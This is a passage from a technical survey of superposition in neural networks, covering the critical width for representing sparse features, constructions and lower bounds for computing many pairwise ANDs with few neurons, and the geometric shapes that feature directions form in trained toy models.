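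They found that large trained networks treat all features nearly alike. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the weight from each feature to its own output was 1.29 ± 0.01 and each bias was −0.18 ± 0.01. The interference in each output is a sum of many small terms, so it behaves like Gaussian noise. If the symmetry is exact, every output has the form

ReLU(a(x + ν) + b)

where ν is the noise. Only a, b and the variance of ν are unknown. By an argument much like the one for the Welch bound, the variance is at least (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1), which is the variance of one feature times the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps. Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix that reaches this minimum from a regular pattern of plus and minus ones (plotted, it looks like a Persian rug). After they tuned a and b, its loss matched that of trained networks, so the individual weights don't matter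 as long as these few statistics are right.

For sparse features, the loss per feature is about p/3 when m is far below E, the same as if the model dropped every feature. When m is far above E but still well below n, the loss is of order p·E/m, up to logarithms. Cowsik and colleagues showed that replacing ReLU with another function of each separate reading can improve this by little more than a constant factor, because a single reading doesn't contain enough information to separate the feature's value from the noise. Sparse optimisation can reach zero error because it uses all m numbers in the hidden layer jointly.

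### From partial to full representation

Cowsik and colleagues assumed that the network represents every feature. Guo and colleagues tested when this assumption holds by training the ReLU output model at many widths, mostly with 10,000 features. All features had the same importance and the same p, and active values were uniform between 0 and 2.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with direction vectors of substantial length and one with vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. In wide networks, all the vectors had nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues counted the represented features as

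r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

r equals the number of features with nonzero vectors if those vectors all have the same length. As m increased, r rose continuously until it reached n. It was larger than m throughout, so there was superposition on both sides of the transition. The transition doesn't lead to a regime without superposition, though Elhage and colleagues had taken sharp transitions as a reason to hope for one.

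Guo and colleagues explained the result with an approximation they call partial random projection. It assumes that the network represents r features, with equal vector lengths and equal biases, and drops the other n − r. It then replaces interference with Gaussian noise. The noise variance is the number of active represented features, times their average squared value, times the Welch minimum for r directions in m dimensions. When r is much larger than m, that minimum is about 1/m, the same as for random directions.

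With these values, a dropped feature costs about 4p/3. If E is large but much smaller than m, and m is much smaller than r, a represented feature costs about

(2/3)·p·(r/n)·(E/m)·log(n/E)

The factor E/m comes from the noise, and the logarithm comes from the bias. Most features are inactive in any given input, so the bias must be about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations below zero to suppress the noise in their outputs. This negative bias also distorts the values of the active features.

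Writing f = r/n for the fraction of features that the network represents, the average loss per feature is

L = p·[(2/3)·f²·(E/m)·log(n/E) + (4/3)·(1 − f)]

The best fraction is f = m/(E log(n/E)), as long as this is below 1. It reaches 1 at the critical width

m* = E log(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this is 50 × log 200, or about 265. At half that width, representing all the features would give the same loss as dropping them all. The best solution is to represent half the features, because each extra feature adds noise to all the others.

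The figure of 265 is correct only up to a constant. Guo and colleagues place the trained networks with these settings in the full-representation phase from a width of 350 upwards. The general formula also includes a factor, equal to 1 here, that depends on the spread of the active values. This factor would fall to zero if all active values were equal, but in the trained networks a smaller spread raised the critical width. Solving the approximation numerically instead of using the simplified formula gives the correct trend. The formula predicted the dependence on E better. When Guo and colleagues divided m by E log(n/E), the transitions for different values of E lined up.

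Well below m*, the loss is close to 4E/(3n) and depends only weakly on width. Well above it, the loss is about

(2/3)·E²/(mn)·log(n/E)

so doubling the width halves it, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. (Researchers have also tested the 1/m law on language models.) With n = 10,000 and E = 50, the loss is about 0.0067 if the network drops everything and about 0.0009 at m = 1,000. Trained networks do slightly better than predicted in the full-representation phase. They arrange their directions so that large positive noise, the kind that gets through the ReLU, is rarer than in a Gaussian distribution.

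This transition is gentler than the one in the two-feature model, where the best weight jumped and the slope of the loss changed suddenly. In the simplified formula, the loss is p(4/3 − 2m/(3m*)) below the critical width and 2p·m*/(3m) above it. The two expressions have the same value and slope at m*, but different curvature. Each feature is still either represented or dropped, but representing one more increases the loss from representing the others, so the number represented rises gradually with width. The transition is sharp only in the limit of large E and m, with n much larger than both.

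### The connection to compressed sensing

The upper bound in the 2022 paper requires m to be at least of order np·log(1/p). Since E = np and 1/p = n/E, this is E log(n/E), the same expression as the critical width. It is also the compressed-sensing width k log(n/k), with E, the average number of active features, in place of k.

The expression also explains why some claims about capacity are linear and others exponential. Suppose 265 dimensions hold 10,000 features with 50 active, and the number of dimensions doubles to 530. If p stays the same, the number of features doubles to 20,000, with 100 active. If the number active stays at 50, the number of features rises to two million, because n/E grows as the exponential of m/E.

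The match is good evidence that the same balance of sparsity and width governs both problems, but it doesn't prove that the two transitions are the same. In compressed sensing, k log(n/k) is roughly the information needed to specify which k of the n features are active, while in the calculation by Guo and colleagues, the logarithm comes from the bias that suppresses noise. The transitions also have different effects. Sparse optimisation recovers the input exactly when the width is large enough and fails when it isn't, whereas the toy model still makes errors above m*, and below it the best solution gives up some features to keep the others readable. The ReLU readout also matches this scaling only for typical inputs, since in the worst case it needs a width of nearly k².

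Guo and colleagues suggest that the width at which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions is also the width below which full representation stops being worthwhile. They cite *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* for this, but its theorem for random inputs only gives conditions under which decoding succeeds, without showing that decoding fails when they are not met. The abrupt changes in the 2022 phase diagrams occur in models with two or three features, while compressed sensing has sharp thresholds only in the limit of large n, and none of these results connects the two.

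### Uneven frequencies

Real features vary in frequency, so Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−γ) while keeping E fixed. A larger γ makes the frequencies more uneven. As the width grows, the network represents the most frequent features first and the rarest last. Uneven frequencies therefore raise the critical width, but they lower the loss.

Among the represented features, the more frequent ones get a larger share of the dimensions, so they receive less interference, need less filtering, and have biases closer to zero. Guo and colleagues derived these trends by treating small differences in frequency as a correction to the uniform case. With γ = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most common feature is already about five times as frequent as the average, and the calculation correctly predicts the direction of the changes but overstates their size.

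The transition occurs only up to a γ of about 1. At γ = 2, the lengths of the feature vectors vary continuously from common to rare features even in narrow networks, so there is no clear boundary between represented and dropped features. Guo and colleagues also varied how much the number of active features fluctuates between inputs, while keeping all features equally frequent. Larger fluctuations raised the critical width, and they increased the loss once the network represented every feature. These tests cover only correlations that are the same for every pair of features, and the theory has no comparable result for features that occur together in particular groups.

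## Constructions that compute many functions with few neurons

The results so far concern how many features a layer can store. A network also has to combine features, for example to detect text that is both in French and about law, and storage capacity doesn't determine how many such combinations a layer can compute. A linear map can carry thousands of overlapping features from one layer to the next, but it can only add them up. Computing an AND takes a nonlinear step, which happens in the neurons, and there are fewer neurons than functions to compute.

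One ReLU neuron can compute one AND. If features x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) defined the "universal AND" task as computing the AND of every pair in one layer. They asked how many neurons are enough for this if only a few features are active at a time.

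Hänni and colleagues require each pair to have a fixed linear readout that comes within ε of the correct answer on every input with at most k active features. A looser standard would require only a threshold that separates the yes cases from the no cases, but later layers can't always compute with features that meet only this standard. Suppose a feature counts as present whenever a number x is above zero, however slightly. The output of a ReLU layer changes continuously with its input, so it can't be near 0 at x = 0 and near 1 just above it. Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that the AND of two such features may not even be separable by a threshold after another layer. Their example, with features x > 0 and y > 0, doesn't show this, because x − ReLU(x − y) is the smaller of the two numbers and is positive exactly when both are.

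### One layer for every pair

The construction starts by connecting each neuron to each input with probability c. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If j of a neuron's connected inputs are active, it outputs j − 1, or 0 if j is 0. The neuron therefore detects whether at least two of these inputs are active, but not which ones.

We read the AND of a pair of inputs by averaging all the neurons that connect to both. When both inputs are active, all of these neurons fire. When only one is active, each neuron fires only if it also connects to some other active input.

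With 1,000 inputs, two of them active, 10,000 neurons and c = 0.1, a given pair of inputs shares about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons. If both inputs in the pair are active, all 100 neurons output 1 and the reading is exactly 1. If only one is active, the active input outside the pair connects to about a tenth of the 100 neurons, which gives a false reading of about 0.1. If neither is active, a neuron fires only if it connects to both active inputs, and the false reading is about 0.01.

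A threshold of 1/2 separates these cases. Because the wiring is random, the false readings vary, mostly between 0.04 and 0.16. There are about 500 million ways to combine a pair with one other input, but the chance that even one false reading reaches 1/2 is at most about two in a billion. The 10,000 neurons therefore compute 499,500 ANDs, or about 50 per neuron.

Each extra active input adds about c to the reading of any pair with at least one active member, so with six active inputs the average false reading reaches 0.5. To keep it below ε, c has to be about ε/k. But a pair shares only mc² neurons, and there must be enough of them for their average to be reliable, so the width grows roughly as k²/ε². The number of inputs affects the width much less, because the neurons needed per pair grow only with the logarithm of that number.

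### The theorem's widths

For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of order

log⁸(n)/ε²

is enough when each input has its own entry. They set c to log²(n)/√m, so that each pair shares about log⁴(n) neurons. The number of ANDs grows as n², while the required width grows more slowly than any power of n.

The theorem is of little use at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, log⁸(n) is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ in base 2. Much of this size comes from the proof, which covers any fixed k and isn't optimized to keep the factors small. With two active inputs and c = 0.1, a count like the one in the example shows that 12,000 neurons are enough for a million inputs and 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs, with a chance of failure below one in a thousand.

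In that calculation, the million inputs still arrive separately. If they arrive in superposition, each neuron must read its inputs from a compressed layer, and it adds up the errors of all the inputs it connects to, including the inactive ones. Each neuron connects to about cn inputs, and interference shifts each reading by about √(k/m). With c near 1/√m, the total error in a neuron is about √(kn)/m^(3/4), which is small only if m is well above (kn)^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives a width of n^(2/3) for this case, which agrees with this estimate. The theorem gives a smaller width, √n/ε² up to logarithms, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

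In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) later studied the minimum number of neurons needed for tasks of this kind. They describe the one-layer AND construction as working in "partial superposition".

The same design extends to larger ANDs. With a bias of −2, a neuron fires only when at least three of its inputs are active, and each further decrease of 1 requires one more active input. Any yes/no function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, the XOR of x and y (one or the other but not both) is x + y − 2(x AND y). One layer can therefore compute many small circuits of logic gates. However, the number of inputs an output can depend on doubles with each level of gates, so the required width grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

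### Untrained networks already do it

Hänni and colleagues also proved that random weights are enough. If we draw every weight independently from a normal distribution and set the biases to zero, then with high probability the AND of every pair of inputs can be read to within ε, at a width of order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

The readout for a pair x and y adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from x and y have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so these neurons have larger outputs on average after the ReLU. The total is therefore positive, and we can rescale it to 1. When y is inactive, its weights don't affect the outputs, but their signs still split the neurons at random into those the readout adds and those it subtracts, so the outputs cancel on average. With 10,000 neurons and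 two active inputs, the false readings scatter around zero with a typical size of about 0.04.

The method also works for inputs in superposition, provided the input vectors all have about the same length. One corollary covers any number of features up to a fixed power of the width, so the √n in the earlier theorem isn't a lower limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks trained on the universal AND, notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference. The random layer is an exception, since every neuron connects to every input.

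This result implies that a function can be readable from a network that doesn't use it. Researchers often look for a feature with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity. A probe that finds the AND of two features may have found only a by-product of random mixing. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, as Sam Marks observed, probes can detect the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. They recommend the same caution about features found by sparse autoencoders. To show that a network uses a function, researchers have to change the corresponding activity and see whether later layers respond.

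The proofs build their readouts from known weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the proofs don't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find the same readouts, or that training would produce the designed networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) give some evidence on the second point in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They found that a trained network had a sparse code much like the random wiring.

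### Correcting errors between layers

Later layers of a deep network compute on the results of earlier ones, which contain errors. Each neuron adds up many slightly wrong values, so its output can have a larger error than its inputs. If this happens at every layer, the errors may grow exponentially with depth.

Hänni and colleagues deal with this by inserting layers that only clean up the code. These layers rely on the features being yes/no, so that a value of 0.9 or 1.1 must be a distorted 1. Each feature has a codeword, a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. The correction layer works in three steps:

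1. It reads every feature from the noisy input.
2. It adds each feature's reading to the neurons in its codeword, with the assigned signs.
3. It rounds the total in each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

Pairs of ReLUs round values to whole numbers. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3. Adding shifted copies of it gives a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, which removes any error smaller than 1/3.

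For example, with a million neurons and two million features, two of them active, each codeword has about 700 neurons and each neuron belongs to about 1,400 codewords. If every reading is off by 0.002 in a random direction, the errors in a neuron add up to about 0.002 × √1,400, or 0.07, and rounding removes them. The new code still has interference, because the codewords of active features can overlap with others. Two codewords share half a neuron on average, so the new readings are off by only about 0.001.

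This also shows how many features the method can handle. For a fixed k, a neuron belongs to about n/√m codewords, so incoming errors of size ε add up to about ε·√n/m^(1/4). Even with the smallest errors a code of this width can achieve, about 1/√m, the total is too large to round away once n exceeds about m^(3/2).

A network that alternates correction layers with layers that compute ANDs could imitate a deep circuit of logic gates. Hänni and colleagues state that if the circuit has n gates per level and at most k values are active at every level, the network needs a width of about n^(2/3)·k², up to logarithmic factors, and twice the circuit's depth. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in n, and the result allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs.

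The paper's appendix contains a proof for the correction layer, but the paper only sketches the argument for the deep circuit. The sketch gives a reason why correction should stop errors from growing, but doesn't track them through the whole network. Shi and colleagues also describe the supporting material as a draft. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the forum post that grew into the paper, overstates the result by calling it a formal proof. It is also unknown whether training ever produces correction layers, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list as an open question.

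### Whole circuits in one network

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the approach from logic gates to whole small networks, called circuits. Suppose there are T circuits with w neurons per layer each, and one large network with m neurons per layer, where m is smaller than Tw. The large network must compute every active circuit correctly, as long as no more than k circuits are active on any input.

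The limit depends more on the number of weights than on the number of neurons. Each layer of the large network has about m² weights, and each layer of a circuit has w². If the circuits are independent, the large network's weights must contain enough information to specify all of them, so the number of circuits, T, can't be much larger than m²/w². For 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, m²/w² is 62,500, compared with 250 circuits if each had its own neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel argued that their construction comes within a factor of k of this limit, up to logarithms.

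Their construction gives each circuit neuron several copies in the large network, so each large neuron serves many circuits. If another active circuit disturbs a few of the copies, the average of all the copies is still nearly right. Interference between the circuits' inputs was more serious in their analysis. These inputs share directions in the large network, so an active circuit also produces small false inputs for the others.

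Their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. The post has carried a correction notice since August 2025, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a revised construction. The original calculation underestimated the errors that pass through inactive circuits. Some of an active circuit's activity spills into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The weights of those circuits still process this activity and pass it back to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. Without suppression, the error is multiplied by about √(Tw/m) at each layer, so it grows whenever Tw exceeds m.

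The revised construction requires each circuit to ignore small inputs while it is inactive. A negative bias can achieve this by keeping the circuit's ReLUs at zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using, which are a small fraction of the total. The average error at layer l is now about

√((l − 1)·k·T·w²/m²)

so the squared error grows only in proportion to depth. The construction also ensures that neurons from two different circuits have at most one copy in common, and it reassigns the copies at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

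For every circuit to work on every input, T must stay below about m²/(k²w²), up to logarithmic factors. By comparison, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m.

The noise from inactive circuits first appears in the second layer. In the first layer, the designer can avoid most of the error by choosing where to place the inputs. A toy model with a single computing layer therefore leaves out the main problem in deeper networks.

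### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition* reports a test of the revised construction in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4. If the circuits didn't share neurons, only 250 would fit. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times by its own fixed angle, but only if an on/off indicator is 1. The indicator is needed because inactive circuits must ignore small noise, and a plain rotation would rotate that noise too. Every circuit neuron has six copies.

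With one active circuit, the average result was better than a constant guess for the first four rotations. With two or three active, it was better for only the first three. In the worst case with one active circuit, all 557 circuits were still better than the constant guess for two rotations. With three active, at least one circuit was no better than the constant guess on its first rotation for some input.

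These failures came much earlier than the theory suggests. For one active circuit, the post's error formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, while a constant guess has an error of 1. The formula assumes that the noise never switches on neurons that should be off. In the test, the noise eventually switched some of them on, and these let through more noise, which switched on others. The post's term for this runaway growth is "seizure".

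According to an author's comment under the post, the theory works when Tw²/m² is below 0.004. For 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, this allows 250 circuits, the same number as would fit without sharing neurons. Larger networks should do better, because this limit grows with m², while the number of circuits that fit without sharing grows only with m. If the same threshold holds for 10,000 neurons, a network could run 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500.

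Correction layers might keep the computation accurate for longer, but they only work for values from a fixed set, so they could restore the on/off indicator but not a vector that can point in any direction.

### An exact construction for one active circuit

In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson (2025) avoided noise altogether by assuming that exactly one circuit is active on each input. The construction divides the large network's neurons into blocks, each as wide as one circuit, and assigns a pair of blocks to every circuit. Extra neurons carry labels that identify the pair.

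Suppose a circuit has blocks A and B. The network first loads the input into block A. The next layer uses the label for B to apply a large negative bias to every other block, so only block B can be active. The weights from A to B carry out the circuit's first layer. The following layer uses the label for A in the same way, and the weights from B back to A carry out the circuit's second layer. The computation keeps alternating between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

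The number of circuits depends on the number of pairs of blocks. With 1,000 neurons (not counting those for the labels) in 100 blocks of ten, there are up to 10,000 ordered pairs, and therefore up to that many circuits. This matches m²/w², the limit set by the number of weights. The network also needs a few extra layers to move the input into its first block and to return the output to a fixed position.

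Gibson tested a similar design, but only with one-layer circuits. Gibson prefers exact constructions because neural networks can greatly amplify small errors, so an estimate that allows noise in the intermediate layers may have constants too large to give useful numbers for a real network. However, the ping-pong design doesn't extend directly to several active circuits, because each circuit would require the network to silence the others' blocks.

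Comments under the post describe a loophole in how the task counts circuits. The map that places a circuit's input in the large network can also add other information, including a binary description of the circuit's weights. The large network could then be a general-purpose emulator that runs whichever circuit is described to it, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on how many weights the large network has. In a real network, those descriptions would have to be stored somewhere. Considering only circuits much deeper than the large network is wide would partly close the loophole, but the commenter who proposed this called it a "hacky fix".

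## Limits on how much a layer can compute

One layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, but only up to a limit. Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bound on the number of neurons needed in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For the tasks they studied, this number must grow roughly as the square root of the number of outputs. They also designed a network that uses close to the minimum number of neurons.

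### Counting the tasks

In the main family of tasks, the network has n yes/no inputs, at most two of them active at once. Each task is defined by an ordered list of d' pairs of inputs, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. In a second family, the network only has to rearrange its n inputs into a given order. For each family, one architecture must handle every task, and only its parameters (weights and biases) can change between tasks.

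Two different tasks need different parameters, since a network with the same parameters always gives the same outputs. There are d'! ways to order a list of d' pairs, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(d'!) bits, which is of order

d' log d'

For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. Some tasks may have shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in a thousand can be described in even 20 fewer bits, because there are so few short bit strings.

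A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. For a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must therefore be at least of order d' log d', and the width at least of order

√(d' log d')

For a million outputs, this is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. The constants matter, though, because with two layers and 16 bits per weight, 760 neurons can store 18.5 million bits.

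The bit count holds for any activation function and for networks that don't use superposition. A network with one neuron per AND needs just as many bits to specify its connections. Superposition can therefore reduce the number of neurons, but the parameters still need at least this many bits.

A similar bound holds for networks that make mistakes. Adler and Shavit count errors over d' test inputs, one for each pair on the list, with only that pair active. Counting over all inputs would be too lenient. With 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs, so if a million are on the list, a network that always outputs "no" is right for 98% of all pairs. The proof uses a large set of tasks, any two of which differ on more than twice the permitted fraction of test inputs. A network within the error limit is therefore closer to its own task than to any other in the set, so its parameters still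 identify the task. If the network may fail on 10% of the test inputs, a million outputs still require about 14.5 million bits.

The bound depends partly on the order of the outputs. If only the set of pairs matters, specifying a million of the 50 million pairs takes about 7 million bits. If the set includes every pair, only one set is possible, so specifying it takes no bits.

### A network close to the limit

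The network that Adler and Shavit designed has a width of order √d' log d', or about 20,000 neurons for a million outputs, again ignoring constants. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log d'), about 4.5 here. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, with a codeword of about log d' neurons (20 in this example) for each feature. The computation has three steps:

1. A linear map reads each input by averaging the neurons in its codeword, and sends it to the neurons that will compute its ANDs.
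2. These neurons have a bias of −1, so they fire only if they receive two active inputs.
3. A second linear map averages the neurons for each AND and writes the result into a new codeword. ReLUs then set small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1.

In the mathematical design, the linear maps pass through a million separate values, but the designer multiplies their matrices together in advance, so the finished network contains only 20,000 by 20,000 matrices.

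The best way to send inputs to neurons depends on how many outputs each input affects. For inputs that affect few outputs, the network assigns each AND a random set of 20 neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to them. An input that takes part in t ANDs then reaches about 20t neurons. Two such inputs with no AND in common still share about 0.02t² neurons by chance, and these neurons fire when they shouldn't. The average overlap is half a neuron for t = 5, about 20 neurons for t = 32, and 800 for t = 200. A real AND switches on about 20 neurons, so the method works up to t of about d'^(1/4), where d' is the number of outputs. For a million outputs, this limit is about 32.

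An input that affects more than 32 outputs gets one random set of about 630 neurons, which it uses for all its ANDs. Two of these sets share about 20 neurons, and the network reads the AND from this overlap, as in the universal-AND construction. Each neuron picks up small reading errors from every input connected to it, so the method fails if there are too many such inputs. But a list of a million pairs can contain at most about 63,000 of them, which keeps the errors small enough.

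Some ANDs combine a frequently used input with a rarely used one. The frequent input keeps its fixed set of neurons, and the network connects the rare input only to neurons in the sets of the frequent inputs it is paired with. Inputs that appear in more than 1,000 of these mixed ANDs would still cause too much noise, so they get separate neurons in the input code. If two of them are active together, no mixed AND can be true, and an extra neuron switches off the part of the network that computes mixed ANDs.

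Since at most two inputs are active, the designer can test the finished network on every possible input and draw new random sets if it fails. Once the network passes, its outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up when such networks are chained together.

### Storing and computing

A layer with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m outputs in this setting, so doubling its width roughly quadruples the limit. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if the number active at once is fixed.

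This difference is hard to see at a million features because the constants for storage are large. Keeping every overlap below 0.1 took about 5,700 dimensions in the earlier example, more than the 4,500 neurons here. But with a million times as many features, the storage width would only double, while the lower bound for computing would rise by a factor of about 1,400.

Shi and colleagues compare the published widths and warn that they belong to different tasks. The last column below ignores logarithms.

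| Task | Width, up to constants | Increase in width for 100 times as many outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Storing d' features | log d' | very small |
| ANDs of all pairs, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | a power of log d' | very small |
| ANDs of all pairs, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | d'^(1/4), times logarithms | about 3-fold |
| Any ordered list of ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | √(d' log d') | 10-fold |
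| Any ordered list of ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √d' log d' | 10-fold |
| Deep circuits with d' gates per level (Hänni and colleagues) | d'^(2/3), times logarithms | about 22-fold |

The widths for all pairs can grow more slowly than the lower bound for lists without contradicting it, because "all pairs" is a single task and the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. Even random weights will do. To get a particular million ANDs in a particular order, something has to select them. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the readouts do this. Each AND has its own readout of m numbers, and these m·d' numbers, which the width doesn't count, have ample room for the required bits even when m is small. In a network whose outputs are also in superposition, the same information has to fit into the m² weights of each layer.

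Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold at 1/2 makes any readout of the ANDs with an error below 1/2 exact, so exact answers alone don't explain the difference.

### Sharp thresholds for reading ANDs

Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still list both of Adler and Shavit's bounds, with no improvement to either. In October, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a sharper result for a different quantity in *The Ball and the Box*. They calculated how many dimensions a stored vector needs for separate threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features from it, when the feature directions are random and k random features are active.

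Each unit adds the readings of its two features and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a bias. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so 3/2 is the natural bias. With that bias, the vector needs about 8k ln n dimensions for every AND to be right with high probability. The best bias is close to 2 and reduces this to 2k ln n. It is this high because inactive features far outnumber active ones and so produce the largest false readings. These can raise the sum in a "no" case, but a "yes" case involves only active features, so it needs less room for error.

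These constants apply when ln k is much smaller than ln n, and the required width converges to them slowly. If n = k⁴, the layer must still have a width of about 12.5k ln n, even with the best bias. Li and colleagues simulated this case with 1,024 active features, at a width 35% above their estimate of the threshold. A bias close to the best one gave no errors in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with only two error-free trials for a bias of 3/2.

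If the *average* number of errors must go to zero, the constants rise from 8 and 2 to 16 and 4. An active feature with an unusually high reading can cause errors in its ANDs with a huge number of partners at once, so a few very bad cases dominate the average. In one extreme setting, all 4,096 simulated trials had no errors, although the calculated average was about 3 × 10¹⁹ errors per trial.

These widths resemble storage bounds because the calculation doesn't count the threshold units, one for each AND. The result therefore gives precise limits on what later neurons can read from a stored vector, but it doesn't narrow the gap between Adler and Shavit's two bounds.

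### What the bounds leave out

A trained language model computes one function, and the counting argument doesn't apply to any single function. A particular list of a million ANDs may have a simple pattern that a much smaller network can exploit. Adler and Shavit sketch a possible extension in which one architecture is trained on many different shufflings of the same text. If the resulting models all behaved differently enough, a text of r words would require about r log r bits of parameters, but Adler and Shavit don't prove that the models would. They also interpret their bound as a limit on how far one can compress a model. Shi and colleagues reply that this interpretation requires showing that the model's task meets the proof's assumptions.

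Like the correction layers described earlier, the construction works only with yes/no features, so it doesn't cover the absolute-value network from the 2022 paper, whose inputs and outputs are continuous.

Adler and Shavit's design needs many more neurons when more than two inputs can be active at once. To handle v active inputs, it makes many copies of the network and assigns the inputs to them at random, so that every active pair appears in some copy without the other active inputs. This multiplies the width by about v·2^v·log n. With a million inputs and a million outputs, even v = 3 gives a factor of about 480, and the network would need 9.6 million neurons, far more than the one million needed to give each AND its own neuron. A better design may exist. More active inputs also produce more active outputs. Li and colleagues point out that k active features make k(k−1)/2 pairwise ANDs true,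 so ten active features produce 45 active outputs for the next layer to handle.

Some limit on how many features are active at once is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute d' ANDs with far fewer than d'/log d' neurons on inputs with any number of active features. The conjecture implies that no method of finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection is much faster than checking every pair.

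None of these results shows that training finds the efficient solutions. Adler and Shavit cite their later work with Dan Alistarh, in which small trained networks sent the inputs for each output to a shared set of neurons, much as their construction does for rarely used inputs. The network in *Compressed Computation* learned to compute ANDs with few neurons, but it had plenty of parameters, so it didn't come near the theoretical limits.

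Toy Models of Superposition (2022) asked which functions a network can compute in superposition, and whether the computation must have a sparse structure. The theory answers most of this for yes/no features when very few are active at once. A network can compute any list of pairwise ANDs, and it can chain them to compute ANDs of more inputs, although this requires more active features and therefore a much wider network. The activity must be sparse, but the connections don't have to be, since one input can take part in thousands of ANDs. For graded features, there is no comparable account of which functions are possible or how many neurons they need.

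## Trained toy models and the geometry of features

The constructions and bounds in the last two sections concern what a network's weights could do. Experiments are needed to find out which arrangement training reaches. Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions in the trained ReLU output model formed small regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons. Later studies changed the data, the loss and the size of the network, and the shapes often changed too.

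### Plateaus and shapes

The main experiment used n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only p differed between networks. The sum of ‖W_i‖² over all features is roughly the number of represented features, so dividing m by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

One might expect this average to fall smoothly as features get sparser. Instead it stuck at 1 and then, over a wide range of p, at 1/2, where the features formed opposite pairs. The feature dimensionalities of individual features (the fraction of a dimension that each one gets) clustered at several more values:

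| Fraction | Shape | Features | Dimensions | Any two features closer than 90°? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | no |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1/2 | opposite pair | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 | yes |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 | yes |

Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of corners. A square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45°. The fraction was 0 for the remaining features. Doubling m doubled the number of represented features, and n made little difference as long as it was much larger than m. The 30-dimensional network therefore behaved like a collection of one-, two- and three-dimensional pieces at right angles to each other.

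The fractions are evidence of this splitting. Five points spread over an ordinary sphere form a triangle around the equator plus one point at each pole. If the five shared their three dimensions equally, each would get 3/5. The trained networks had features at 2/3 and 1/2 instead, because the polar pair is perpendicular to the triangle and the two groups don't interfere. Similarly, a pentagon with two poles gives five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, rather than seven at 3/7. Small, perpendicular groups also limit how many false signals can reach one readout at once.

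The replications by Redwood Research and OpenAI found the same clustering. Two of the original authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, commented that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for the space and after longer training.

### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also appear in the Thomson problem, which *Kinetic Transition Networks for the Thomson Problem and Smale's 7th Problem* (2016) describes as finding the lowest-energy arrangement of N identical charges on a sphere. The solution is a tetrahedron for four charges and a square antiprism for eight.

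The connection comes from the loss for a single active feature. If every represented feature has length one and the biases are zero, the only part of that loss that depends on the arrangement is

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)²

Feature directions then act like points on a sphere that repel each other only when they are less than 90° apart, unlike electric charges, which repel at any distance.

This cut-off suggests why the plateau at 1/2 is so wide. In m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can all be at least 90° apart, and m opposite pairs reach that number. So with up to two features per dimension, a single feature can be active without causing any false output. Pentagons and antiprisms hold more than two features per dimension, so some of their arrows must be less than 90° apart, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress the resulting signals.

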